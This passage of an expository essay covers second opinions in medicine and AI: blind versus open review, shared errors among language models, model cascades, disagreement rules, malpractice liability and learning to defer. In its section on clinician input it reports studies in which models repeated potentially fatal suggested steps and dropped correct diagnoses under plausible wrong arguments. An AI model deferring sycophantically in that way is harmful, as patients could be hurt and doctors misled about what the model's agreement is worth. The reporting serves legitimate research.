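Each centre chose its own method, so the comparison isn't a trial. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind, even though first readers have no earlier answer to see. That difference was more than half as large as the one between blind and open second readers, so differences between centres, rather than blinding, probably explain much of the gap in recalls. Six centres used both methods, and blind reading went with fewer recalls in those centres too.

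A randomised trial of skin pathologists avoids this problem. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022) had 149 specialists diagnose 18 biopsies of moles and melanomas, and then the same slides again at least a year later. The second time, the researchers showed them another specialist's real diagnosis for a random selection of the slides. That diagnosis was always either more or less severe than their own first diagnosis.

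The pathologists were 1.52 times as likely to move to a more severe diagnosis if they had seen a more severe first opinion, and 1.38 times as likely to move to a milder diagnosis if they had seen a milder one. Those who had earlier said that other people's diagnoses did not influence them at all shifted about as much as the rest. Some changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. Joann Elmore, who helped lead the trial, told UCLA Health that doctors should not see the first opinion "if the goal is to obtain an independent diagnostic opinion."

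The trial shows that first opinions influence second ones, but not that this influence is harmful overall. The researchers showed pathologists only diagnoses that conflicted with their own earlier ones, so a pathologist who had been right the first time could see only a wrong diagnosis. In ordinary practice, the first opinion is often correct and may help the second doctor reach the right answer.

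*Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions* compared the overall accuracy of blind and open second reviews on 100 skin biopsies. Single specialists were right 65.3% of the time. Adding blind reviews raised this to 69.2%, about the same as the 69.9% reached with open reviews. But open reviewers agreed with the first diagnosis more often, and they tended to be more confident when they agreed, even if the diagnosis was wrong. A patient told that two pathologists are sure of a diagnosis therefore has less reason to trust it if the second review was open than if it was blind.

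### Mistakes that blinding can't remove

Readers who don't see each other's diagnoses can still make the same mistakes, because they had the same training or find the same cases hard. This helps explain why second opinions improved skin biopsy diagnoses so little in *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*. A majority vote of independent readers halved the share of diagnoses that were too severe, from 6.3% to 3.1%, but left the share that were too mild unchanged at about 42%.

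Usually only one pathologist raises a false alarm, so two colleagues can outvote him. But when most pathologists consider a biopsy milder than the experts do, a vote confirms the milder diagnosis. The experts' diagnosis was defined as the right answer here, so the pathologists may have followed a different convention rather than overlooked something. Either way, adding more pathologists who judge biopsies the same way would not help.

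Second opinions help more on other tasks. In *External quality assessment (EQA) program for the immunohistochemical detection*, a Chinese study of breast cancer slides stained to guide treatment, second opinions raised agreement with the reference scores from 81% to 91%. How much a second opinion helps depends on whether the readers tend to make the same mistakes, which we can't tell from a single reader's error rate.

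### What to hide from the second reader

Withholding the first opinion from the second doctor protects her independence but may deprive her of useful information. In *Do first opinions affect second opinions?*, Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues (2012) point out that a doctor who weighs an earlier opinion may make a better-informed decision, though the opinion may also influence her without her noticing.

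A first opinion mixes evidence with a conclusion. Suppose the family doctor writes to the dermatologist that the mole has doubled in size since spring and that he thinks it is harmless. She needs to know about the change in size because she can't see it for herself, but she doesn't need his conclusion until she has examined the mole.

Pathologists benefit from clinical information. *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis* reports how a panel judged 99 skin lesions, first from the slides alone and later with that information. The number of lesions on which the panel agreed completely rose from 36 to 51. More agreement doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy, because a misleading fact could lead everyone to the same wrong diagnosis. That risk is also a reason to recheck important facts instead of copying them from the first doctor's notes.

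The first doctor's conclusion is useful information if he is good. Whether to reveal it to the second doctor depends on how the second opinion will be used. If she will make the decision alone, she should eventually know everything, including what he thought. If a patient or a third doctor will compare the two opinions, she should form hers before learning his. Otherwise the first doctor's view counts twice, once in his own opinion and again in hers.

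Doctors can form independent opinions and then confer. The study that compared blind and open reviews of skin biopsies suggests that the second pathologist make a diagnosis before seeing the first pathologist's, and that the two discuss the case if they differ. That way they have a record of what each thought independently and can still pool what they know.

### When the second opinion comes from an AI model

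A doctor who tells an AI model what he suspects and then asks for its view is requesting an open second opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured what difference this makes. They took 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, some at several levels of reasoning effort, which made 21 versions in all. Each version listed possible diagnoses and next steps under three conditions, 20 times per case:

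- It saw only the description of the patient.
- It also saw an expert's list of diagnoses, which included the correct one, and sensible next steps.
- It also saw a misleading list, from which the researchers had removed the correct diagnosis. They had replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest, many of them potentially harmful.

The models were instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician, but the expert's list still raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and all 21 versions improved. The misleading list lowered that share by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 versions. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's did not fall at its highest reasoning setting.

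The expert's list contained the answer, so a model could improve just by copying it. Copying was clearly common, since the share of answers with at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20% to 54%. The misleading list only left the answer out and did not argue for a wrong one. The results therefore don't show that good advice helps four times as much as bad advice hurts.

The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Independent clinicians had rated how much harm each misleading next step could do. On average, a model repeated 41% of the steps that could cause severe harm, and 32% of those that could cause death, in at least one of the 20 runs. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut these figures to 10% and 5%, while retaining 73% of the expert's helpful steps. This filter works like a vote among 20 readers with identical training, so it removes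 occasional mistakes but not the ones a model makes nearly every time. GPT-4o still repeated 30% of the potentially fatal steps.

In another test, Lopez and colleagues had a clinician argue with the model about its final diagnosis. GPT-4o changed its diagnosis after 100% of the correct arguments when it had been wrong, and after 97% of the plausible but incorrect ones when it had been right. A doctor learns almost nothing when a model like that changes its answer to match his. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering changed their diagnoses after about 27% of the correct arguments and 6% of the incorrect ones. When one of these models switches to the doctor's diagnosis, that is better evidence that he is right, but they also kept most of their wrong diagnoses when given a correct argument.

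When the researchers added a statement that the clinician wasn't confident, GPT-5 recovered the 10 points of accuracy it had lost to misleading lists and kept the benefit of expert ones. But the statement did not reliably stop it from repeating the most dangerous steps. Lopez and colleagues also advise doctors who use easily swayed models to get the model's list before entering their own, which might help in the same way as a blind first reading.

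The study used short, polished arguments and did not test how doctors react to the models' answers. Some of the cases may have been in the models' training data. That would probably make the models harder to mislead, so bad advice could do more harm with unfamiliar patients. GPT-4o showed the same tendency to copy in a smaller test, which used lists that 28 real clinicians had written for six unpublished cases.

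### When should one model consult another?

A cascade needs a rule for when the cheap model should pass a question to the stronger one. The cheap model's uncertainty isn't a good enough reason if the stronger model would be wrong too.

Suppose a mistake costs $1 and a call to the stronger model costs 10 cents. The cheap model has a 60% chance of answering a certain question correctly. If the stronger model's chance is 90%, passing the question on saves an expected 30 cents, which is more than the call costs. If its chance is 65%, the saving is only 5 cents, and the system should keep the cheap answer or try something else. Some of the rules that *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) tests therefore estimate how much better the next model would do, instead of only how likely the current one is to be wrong.

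Designers can easily overestimate the benefit of deferring to a stronger model because the questions passed to it are harder than average. For example, suppose a cheap model answers 800 of 1,000 questions, gets 98% of them right and passes on the other 200. The stronger model is right 95% of the time overall but only 80% of the time on those 200. Using the 95% figure, a designer would expect 784 + 190 = 974 correct answers. The two models together would produce 784 + 160 = 944, slightly fewer than the 950 the stronger model would get right if it answered every question.

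*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) measured this mistake on 1,319 school mathematics questions. The stronger model's average accuracy implied that the cascade would get 98.92% right, but it got 97.95%. This was still as accurate as using the stronger model every time (97.88%), and it cost less than half as much. A router that chose a model by reading the question was no more accurate on 2,500 new questions than sending the same proportion to each model at random.

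Cascades can also save money in grading students' work. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), small models graded answers and passed the ones they were less confident about to a larger model. This cut costs by 76% with a pair of Claude models, 49% with GPT models and 81% with Gemini models, compared with using the larger model for every answer. For the Claude and GPT pairs, the loss in grading quality was too small to distinguish from chance. But the researchers chose the confidence thresholds on the same data used to measure the results, which makes the cascades look better than they would in use.

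Most cascades in both of these tests aimed to match the stronger model for less money. Beating the stronger model is harder. In one set of comparisons in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), most cascades were no more accurate than the better of their two models. One of them sent 95% of its cases to the second model and did no better than that model alone, so the first model was nearly useless. Another cascade combined models that were right 86% and 91% of the time and reached 93%, though that gain could be due to chance. A cascade can beat both of its models only if the first is right about some cases that the second gets wrong, and the system can identify those cases.

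### How often do different models make the same mistakes?

Language models learn from overlapping text, often with similar methods, so a second model may make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

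Models agreed on more of their mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed on more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Some of this agreement may have causes other than shared training. A question may have one tempting wrong answer that would also fool most people. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the correct answer and be marked wrong, which could explain part of the pattern among the most accurate models.

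*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even larger overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best model alone (90.5%). The vote did worse partly because it counted weak models' answers equally with the best model's.

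Several studies from 2026 measured the error correlation, most of them using models as judges that rate or label text. They converted the correlation into an *effective number* of judges, meaning how many fully independent judges would provide as much evidence. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, *SynthAVE* (2026) gives the effective number as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
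|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 | about 0.2, implied by the formula | 3.5 |

As the number of judges grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges. With a correlation of 0.36, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones. In the study with nine judges, all nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If the judges had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

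Using a model from another developer reduces shared errors somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, the wording of the instructions or the random starting point of training did not eliminate shared errors. Its panel still provided less evidence than four independent judges would.

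These correlations are no higher than the rough estimate for two Dutch radiologists reading blind. The tasks are too different for a real comparison, but the correlations give no reason to think that models share mistakes much more than people with the same training do. Forecasting may be an exception. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predict the answers to 568 questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Those figures compare the size and direction of errors, not just whether an answer was right, so they can't be used in the formula for two readers. The human figures also come from different questions.

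### What a second model's agreement is worth

We can combine these measurements in a rough calculation. Suppose two models each get 20% of four-option questions wrong. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both would be right 64% of the time and would give the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time. When they agreed, they would be wrong only 2% of the time.

If the two models' errors correlate at 0.34, as between model families in *SynthAVE*, and they choose the same wrong option in 60% of their shared mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found, then both are right 69% of the time and give the same wrong answer 5.7% of the time. An answer they agree on then has a 7.5% chance of being wrong. If they choose the same wrong option in 87% of their shared mistakes, as in the Colombian test, that chance is nearly 11%.

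The second model's agreement is still useful because it cuts the chance of error from 20% to around 10%. But a designer who assumed independence would expect 2%, and might let the system act without further checks when it should not. Designers can avoid this by testing both models on the same questions with known answers and counting how often they give the same wrong answer. The questions need to be like the ones the system will face, because the correlation varies so much between tasks.

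All of these figures come from models that answered separately. If the second model sees the first one's answer, the clinician experiments suggest that its agreement could be worth even less, although those experiments used advice from people, not from other models. For an independent check, a system should therefore give the second model the question and the evidence, but withhold the first answer until the second model has replied. In Anthropic's advisor arrangement, the larger model reads the smaller one's whole conversation. This gives the larger model the context it needs to help with the task, but its approval of the plan so far isn't an independent second opinion.

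## Who decides when the opinions differ, and who is responsible?

When two opinions conflict, the doctor who asked for advice decides after a consultation, and the patient decides after a second opinion. In screening programmes, a third reader may decide, or the two readers may discuss the case until they agree. For some cancers, hospitals convene a panel of specialists from several fields to agree on a diagnosis and treatment.

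A doctor who weighs a colleague's opinion against his own isn't impartial. The patient doesn't have that problem, but usually can't tell which doctor is right. A third reader can examine the evidence afresh, but that takes another professional's time, and a panel takes several people's.

### How well arbitration works in breast screening

The rules for settling disagreements differ between screening programmes. In the Dutch programme that Duijm and colleagues studied, two radiologists who disagreed discussed the case, and the patient was referred if either still wanted a referral. In Norway, each reader scores the images from 1 (normal) to 5. If either gives a score of 2 or more, the two readers discuss the case and consult a third if they can't agree.

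*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) followed 487,118 Norwegian women. The readers of their mammograms disagreed about roughly 35,800 of them, recalled 8,810 of those and found 697 cancers, or one for every 51 disagreements. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) reports 128 cancers from 5,635 cases, or one in 44, in Coventry, where a third reader settles disagreements.

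Cancers on which the two readers disagreed made up 23% of all those found at screening in Norway but only 3.6% in Coventry. In *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography*, Batohi, Rahim and colleagues (2013) reported 8.5% for a London hospital. Norway's figure may be higher partly because a score of 2, meaning "probably benign", is enough to count as a disagreement there.

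The Norwegian readers also cleared 30,242 women after discussion. Of these, 117 received a cancer diagnosis before their next screening, a rate of 3.9 per 1,000, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 among women whom both readers had cleared without discussion. Women cleared after discussion therefore have a higher risk, though both groups get the same negative result.

Using an AI system as the second reader changes what arbitrators have to do. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took the past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres and replaced the second reader's decision with a Google system's. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases as they would in practice.

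| | Two human readers | One human reader and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer: either reader flagged them | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Women with cancer: recalled after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Women without cancer: either reader flagged them | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| Women without cancer: recalled after arbitration | 3.5% | 3.2% |

The percentages for women with cancer look low because the study counted every cancer found within 39 months, including those the original readers had missed. The AI found many of these early, but most of that advantage was lost in arbitration.

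With the AI, arbitration spared about 3,900 women without cancer a needless recall and dismissed about 117 women with cancer, or 33 needless recalls avoided for each cancer dismissed. England's 3% threshold for cancer referrals implies that one timely diagnosis is worth about 32 unnecessary referrals. By that rough standard, the benefit of arbitration barely outweighed the harm.

It probably did better than that, because recalling all those women would not have found all the cancers. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, and Warren and colleagues could check where the AI had marked the image for 84 of them. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 cases. In 24 others it had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still overruled the AI.

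Using the AI halved the number of ordinary readings but raised the number of arbitrations by 53%, and by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates 46% fewer ordinary readings and 60% more arbitration readings. Total reading time still fell in both studies. However, some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate, so an AI second reader could save radiographers time while adding to the work of radiologists, who are in short supply in Britain.

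### The rule of disagreement

In breast screening, people make the final decision whenever they disagree with the AI. *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) proposes a similar rule for diagnosis in general. A doctor may use an AI system for a second opinion, and nothing more is needed if it confirms the doctor's diagnosis. If it contradicts that diagnosis, the doctor must ask another doctor.

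The argument starts from disagreements between people. Two qualified doctors with the same evidence are roughly equals, so each should become less confident on learning that the other disagrees. The doctor in charge can't dismiss a colleague's view without justification. They can exchange reasons until one persuades the other, or until they see that they need another test.

Kempt and Nagel think that a doctor can't talk through a disagreement with an AI as he could with a colleague, because the AI doesn't give the kind of reasons a colleague would or respond to his. Its overall accuracy is a reason to take its diagnosis seriously but doesn't settle who is right about a particular patient. The doctor would have to either follow a diagnosis he can't confirm or reject one he can't rebut. They compare this to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and then dies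 before the two can discuss it. In their view, the doctor should not simply adopt that diagnosis, because nobody is left to defend it or take responsibility for it.

This premise fits a system that marks a spot on an image better than it fits a current language model, which will produce long arguments for its answer. But a conversation with a model isn't necessarily an exchange of reasons. In the experiments by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-4o abandoned nearly all its correct diagnoses when a clinician made a plausible case against them, so a doctor who gets such a model to agree has not resolved the disagreement.

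The rule also requires doctors to make their own diagnosis first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), a summary of their paper, Kempt and Nagel expect some doctors to look at the machine's answer and then construct a diagnosis to match. To prevent this, they suggest systems that respond only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis, as well as an appeal to professional ethics. They would relax the rule where no doctor is available, because a machine's diagnosis may be better than none.

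### When the doctor and the AI are both wrong

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that the rule gives too much weight to agreement. A doctor and an AI may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both may be wrong. For example, a radiologist and an AI might both recommend recalling a woman but mark different places on the image as possible cancer. A doctor should therefore have to justify treating the AI's answer as confirmation, just as he would have to justify rejecting it.

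The size of the problem depends on how often the doctor and the AI make the same mistakes. Suppose each gets 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, with an error correlation of 0.5. They disagree on 16% of cases, which the rule sends to another doctor. They give the same wrong answer on another 12%, which nobody reviews. In every 100 cases, the second doctor would therefore see only 8 of the first doctor's 20 errors.

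Jongsma and Sand conclude that a rule calling for another doctor when a doctor and an AI disagree must also call for one when they agree. Every case would then need a second human opinion, and the AI would add work instead of saving it. They see this as a possible reason to reject the rule altogether, and would rather make AI systems easier to interpret and train doctors to supervise them.

Their objection is right about justification, but it doesn't mean that agreements and disagreements need the same amount of checking. The Norwegian figures illustrate this, though both readers there were human. Of the 911 cancers that appeared between screenings, 735 were in women whom both readers had cleared, but the readers had cleared about 437,000 women. Martiniussen and colleagues cite research in which reviewers who knew about the later diagnosis could see 20–25% of such cancers on the earlier mammogram.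 Even a third reader who spotted all of those would have to check about 2,400 women to find one cancer, compared with 51 discussions per cancer when the readers disagreed. Counting cancers found at the next screening would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

A clinic could instead have a second doctor recheck a random sample of the cases where the doctor and the AI agree. That wouldn't catch most of their shared mistakes, but it would show how common those mistakes are, which the clinic can't learn by rechecking only the cases where they disagree.

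### Following the AI, overruling it or asking another doctor

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) argues that no single rule works for every disagreement. Its hypothetical patient is a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, a history of bleeding in the gut and chronic kidney disease. An AI system with a good record recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor would rather give no drug and watch the patient closely.

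If Dr Parker always defers to the AI, she ignores evidence that it may not have. She can see that the patient is stable, and the patient has told her of bad experiences with blood thinners. The AI may be better at comparing the patient's scan and records with those of thousands of others, but she can't tell from its average accuracy how much her additional evidence should count.

If a professional always overrules the AI when they disagree, it can't correct her mistakes. Many guidelines and the European Union's AI Act require that people be able to override such systems, but Pozzi and colleagues complain that the guidelines don't explain when they should. They point to a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, that seriously injured five people after staff overrode a computerised safety system.

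If she asks another doctor, as Kempt and Nagel advise, treatment may come too late. That doctor might also recommend a third treatment, such as a drug that dissolves clots, and leave her with three opinions.

Pozzi and colleagues suggest that she first work out whether the AI lacks evidence she has, or whether they have the same evidence but weigh the risk of bleeding differently. In the first case, she can consider whether the missing facts would change the recommendation. In the second, the patient's own view of the risks matters more than another expert's. She might also choose a short course of blood thinners, which addresses the AI's warning about the clot with a lower risk of bleeding.

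A compromise like this is possible for a drug, but it isn't always the best choice, since it may treat the clot inadequately and still cause a bleed. In screening, the only options are to recall the woman or not. Pozzi and colleagues reject a single standard procedure for all disagreements, but this leaves a busy doctor with little guidance on when to override the AI, which is the same complaint they make about the official guidelines. Their approach seems best suited to treatment decisions that depend on values, while a fixed rule is easier to defend for high-volume diagnosis, where researchers can measure how often the doctor and the AI are each right.

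### Who is liable for the advice

The professional who makes the decision is usually legally responsible for it. Kempt and Nagel note that liability mostly stays with the doctor in charge, even when a second opinion has influenced the diagnosis. They suggest that this arrangement keeps someone accountable without discouraging doctors from helping one another.

In American malpractice law, a doctor who advises on a case can generally be liable only if she has a doctor–patient relationship with the patient. A specialist who examines the patient in a formal consultation has that relationship and can be liable for careless advice, but a colleague who answers a question in a corridor usually doesn't have it. The doctor who asked therefore bears most of the risk of informal advice, including the risk that he described the case badly.

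In *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled that a hospitalist could owe a duty of care to a patient he had never met. A nurse practitioner had phoned him about admitting the patient, and by the nurse practitioner's account, he said that the patient didn't need to be in hospital. The patient died of an infection three days later. The court ruled that he could owe the duty because he could foresee that the nurse practitioner would rely on his answer. It distinguished the call from an informal "curbside" consultation because he was deciding whether the hospital would admit the patient.

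English lawyers have a clearer rule about relying on advice. A solicitor runs the client's case and often asks for an opinion from a barrister, who specialises in court work and particular areas of law. In *Locke v Camberwell Health Authority*, the Court of Appeal held that a solicitor may generally rely on a properly instructed barrister, but must use his own judgement and reject advice that is obviously wrong. The barrister may also be liable for negligent advice.

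Suppose the bakery owner's lawyer were an English solicitor who asked a barrister about the trademark claim without mentioning the owner's visit to the chain's shop. She could not avoid responsibility by relying on the opinion, because she had left out a fact the barrister needed. If she supplied all the facts and the barrister made a subtle mistake about trademark law, she would probably not be held responsible for it. That seems fair, since she asked the barrister because she couldn't have spotted such a mistake herself.

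A doctor who chose the wrong side of a disagreement wasn't necessarily negligent either. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains that English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did, and whether that opinion has a logical basis. Two doctors can therefore choose opposite treatments and both meet the standard. Berz argues that a doctor who rejects a more accurate AI's advice isn't automatically negligent, and should be legally required to follow it only if an institution has approved the system and the doctor can find out enough about it to judge its advice in the case at hand.

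### How mock jurors treat a doctor who overrules an AI

American juries may take a harsher view. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged two imaginary lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other a lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about an AI system that had read the same scan. The results for the brain bleed were:

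| What the mock jurors learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about an AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also found no bleed | 50% |
| The AI also found no bleed, with figures on how often such results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient's family when the AI had flagged the cancer that the radiologist missed, again more than when the AI had missed it too (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). Jurors who knew the AI's error rate were less likely to rule against the radiologist.

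The jurors may have been rational, because the AI's finding the bleed is some evidence that a careful radiologist could have seen it too. That evidence is weaker if the AI often raises false alarms, since a system that flags every scan would also flag this one. The AI's error rate is therefore relevant evidence, and a radiologist's lawyer would want the jury to hear it.

A doctor who expects such verdicts has a reason to follow the AI whatever he believes. Suppose a radiologist thinks a flag is almost certainly a false alarm. Ordering another scan does him very little harm, but if he ignores the flag and is wrong, he may lose a lawsuit. If the threshold formula uses what he stands to lose instead of what the patient does, H is tiny and B is huge, so he should order the scan even when the chance of disease is very small. The rise from 56% to 73% would by itself lower his threshold by only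 about a quarter. But the flag is also on record, which might make a patient more likely to sue.

Lawsuits give a one-sided view of such decisions, because nobody sues over a false alarm that a doctor correctly dismissed. In the London screening study, arbitrators dismissed flags for about 3,900 women without cancer and 117 with it. Only the 117 would have had grounds to complain of a missed cancer. If fear of those complaints made arbitrators accept every flag, the other 3,900 women would be recalled needlessly, and having a human check the AI would achieve nothing.

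Other experiments had similar results. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 American adults judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and harmed the patient. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), American evidence shows that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting such advice. The paper adds that in some other countries liability is determined by court-appointed experts, who may know more about how often an AI is wrong.

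Working habits can also affect the verdict. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a later experiment in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered another missed brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in his duty when he had read the scan once, compared with 53% when he had read it twice, though he made the same mistake in both cases. But reading every scan twice could cancel out the time the AI saves.

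All these participants read short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Bettelheim reports that there are few legal precedents for how AI changes a radiologist's liability. In *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (2026), Bettelheim and Owens report that the American Medical Association wants laws to protect doctors when AI products injure patients. If a law protected doctors who followed a faulty AI but not those who wrongly overruled a good one, it would increase the pressure on doctors to follow the AI.

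### Telling the patient

A patient can settle a disagreement between her doctor and an AI only if she knows about it. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, leave open whether doctors should tell her. English law already requires doctors to explain significant risks and alternatives, as Berz notes, and under official guidance they should also explain uncertainty about a diagnosis. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, an American law review article, goes further and argues that doctors should disclose any meaningful part an AI played in a diagnosis, even if nobody disagreed.

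Disclosing a disagreement may reduce a patient's trust in the doctor. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 135 American adults discussed everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", who recommended a form of talking therapy and then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant. When the assistant agreed, participants found the recommendation more credible. When it disagreed, they thought the medical question was less certain and the doctor was lazier. People who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans reacted especially strongly to the uncertainty.

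Dr. Alex was a chatbot playing a doctor, and the effects appeared only among participants who found it humanlike. The session was also short and the stakes were low, so patients who have known their doctor for years may react differently.

The researchers suggest that doctors explain why the AI might differ, for example because its training data came mostly from people unlike the patient. They also suggest a gentler wording, saying that one of the tools has highlighted some points worth exploring. That may preserve trust, but a patient who hears only this might not realise that she has received two conflicting opinions or could ask for a third.

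## How can an AI system know when to defer?

An AI system that defers for accuracy has to weigh the mistakes it would avoid against the cost of asking. It should defer when

(AI's chance of error − expert's chance of error) × cost of an error > cost of asking

The reasoning is the same as behind Pauker and Kassirer's threshold, except that this rule also allows for the expert's mistakes.

Suppose an AI system reads a chest X-ray and has an 8% chance of being wrong. A mistake costs $10,000, and asking a radiologist costs $200.

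| | AI decides alone | AI asks a radiologist with a 5% error rate | AI asks a radiologist with a 7% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of errors | $800 | $500 | $700 |
| Cost of asking | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| Total | $800 | $700 | $900 |

Suppose an AI system has an 8% chance of being wrong, a mistake costs $10,000, and consulting a radiologist costs $200. The system should defer to a radiologist who is wrong 5% of the time, because consulting her saves $300 in expected mistakes. A radiologist who is wrong 7% of the time is also more accurate than the system, but consulting her saves only $100, so the system should not defer to her. The break-even error rate for a radiologist is 6%. If the system's own chance of error were below 2%, it should not consult anyone, because even a perfect radiologist would save less than $200.

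All these percentages must apply to the X-ray in question. A radiologist who is wrong 5% of the time overall may be wrong much more often on the X-rays that are hard for the system, just as the stronger model in a cascade does worse on the questions that reach it.

### From the model's confidence to the expert's

Early researchers considered only the model. According to Doku, C. K. Chow showed in 1970 how a machine should decide when to reject a case, given the cost of rejecting it. Under Chow's rule, the machine answers if its chance of error is below the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. With the figures above, the cut-off is 200/10,000, or 2%. The system would therefore reject the X-ray at an 8% chance of error, whichever radiologist was on duty.

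A designer can partly fix this by adding the expected cost of the expert's mistakes to the cost of a rejection. For the radiologist who is wrong 5% of the time, a rejection then costs $200 + $500 = $700, and the cut-off rises to 7%. For her colleague it rises to 9%, so the system keeps the X-ray. Both answers are now correct, but only under the assumption that each radiologist's error rate is the same on every case.

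An AI system may have an 8% chance of error on each of two X-rays. On one, a rib hides the crucial spot from any reader, and a radiologist would be wrong 10% of the time. On the other, a pacemaker interferes with the system's analysis, but a radiologist would recognise it at once and be wrong 1% of the time. Any rule that uses only the model's confidence has to treat the two X-rays alike. Such rules are still attractive because they need no data on the expert. In a Dutch breast-screening project that Healthcare in Europe (2025) describes, researchers use the AI's uncertainty to choose which mammograms radiologists read.

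*Learning to defer* uses the expert's likely error on each case as well. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced it in 2018 and found that allowing for an expert's strengths and biases could make joint decisions more accurate and fairer than a fixed reject rule would. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag developed a training method that leads to the best rule if there is enough data. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) explains the method. If the system sorts images into ten categories, the designer adds an eleventh option, "defer". Training rewards the system for giving a high score to the right category and, whenever the expert got that image right, to "defer" as well. After training, the system defers when "defer" has the highest score, which should happen when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system's best answer.

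This method requires a record of the expert's answers to the training cases. It also usually leaves out the cost of asking the expert. Pugnana and colleagues include a term for that cost in their account, but note that most research sets it to zero. A system trained with that cost at zero would defer to the radiologist with a 7% error rate and lose $100 each time.

Their own paper replaces the penalty for asking with a limit on how often the system may ask. If a radiologist has time for only 100 of 1,000 X-rays, the system should estimate how much asking about each one would reduce the expected error, then send the radiologist the 100 with the largest reductions, or fewer if fewer would benefit. As with the dermatologist's last free appointment, asking about one case then means losing the benefit of asking about another.

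The expert may also know something missing from the data. For example, Pugnana and colleagues mention a standard nine-item score for patients who may be bleeding from the gut. The score doesn't include whether the patient takes blood thinners.

### CoDoC, an early medical example

In 2023 Google DeepMind and Google Research published CoDoC, a system that decides whether to accept another AI's reading of a medical image or defer to a clinician. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) explain in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that CoDoC does not use the image itself. It learns from past cases, using the AI's confidence that disease was present (from 0 to 1), the clinician's reading, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease. A few hundred cases are typically enough to train it.

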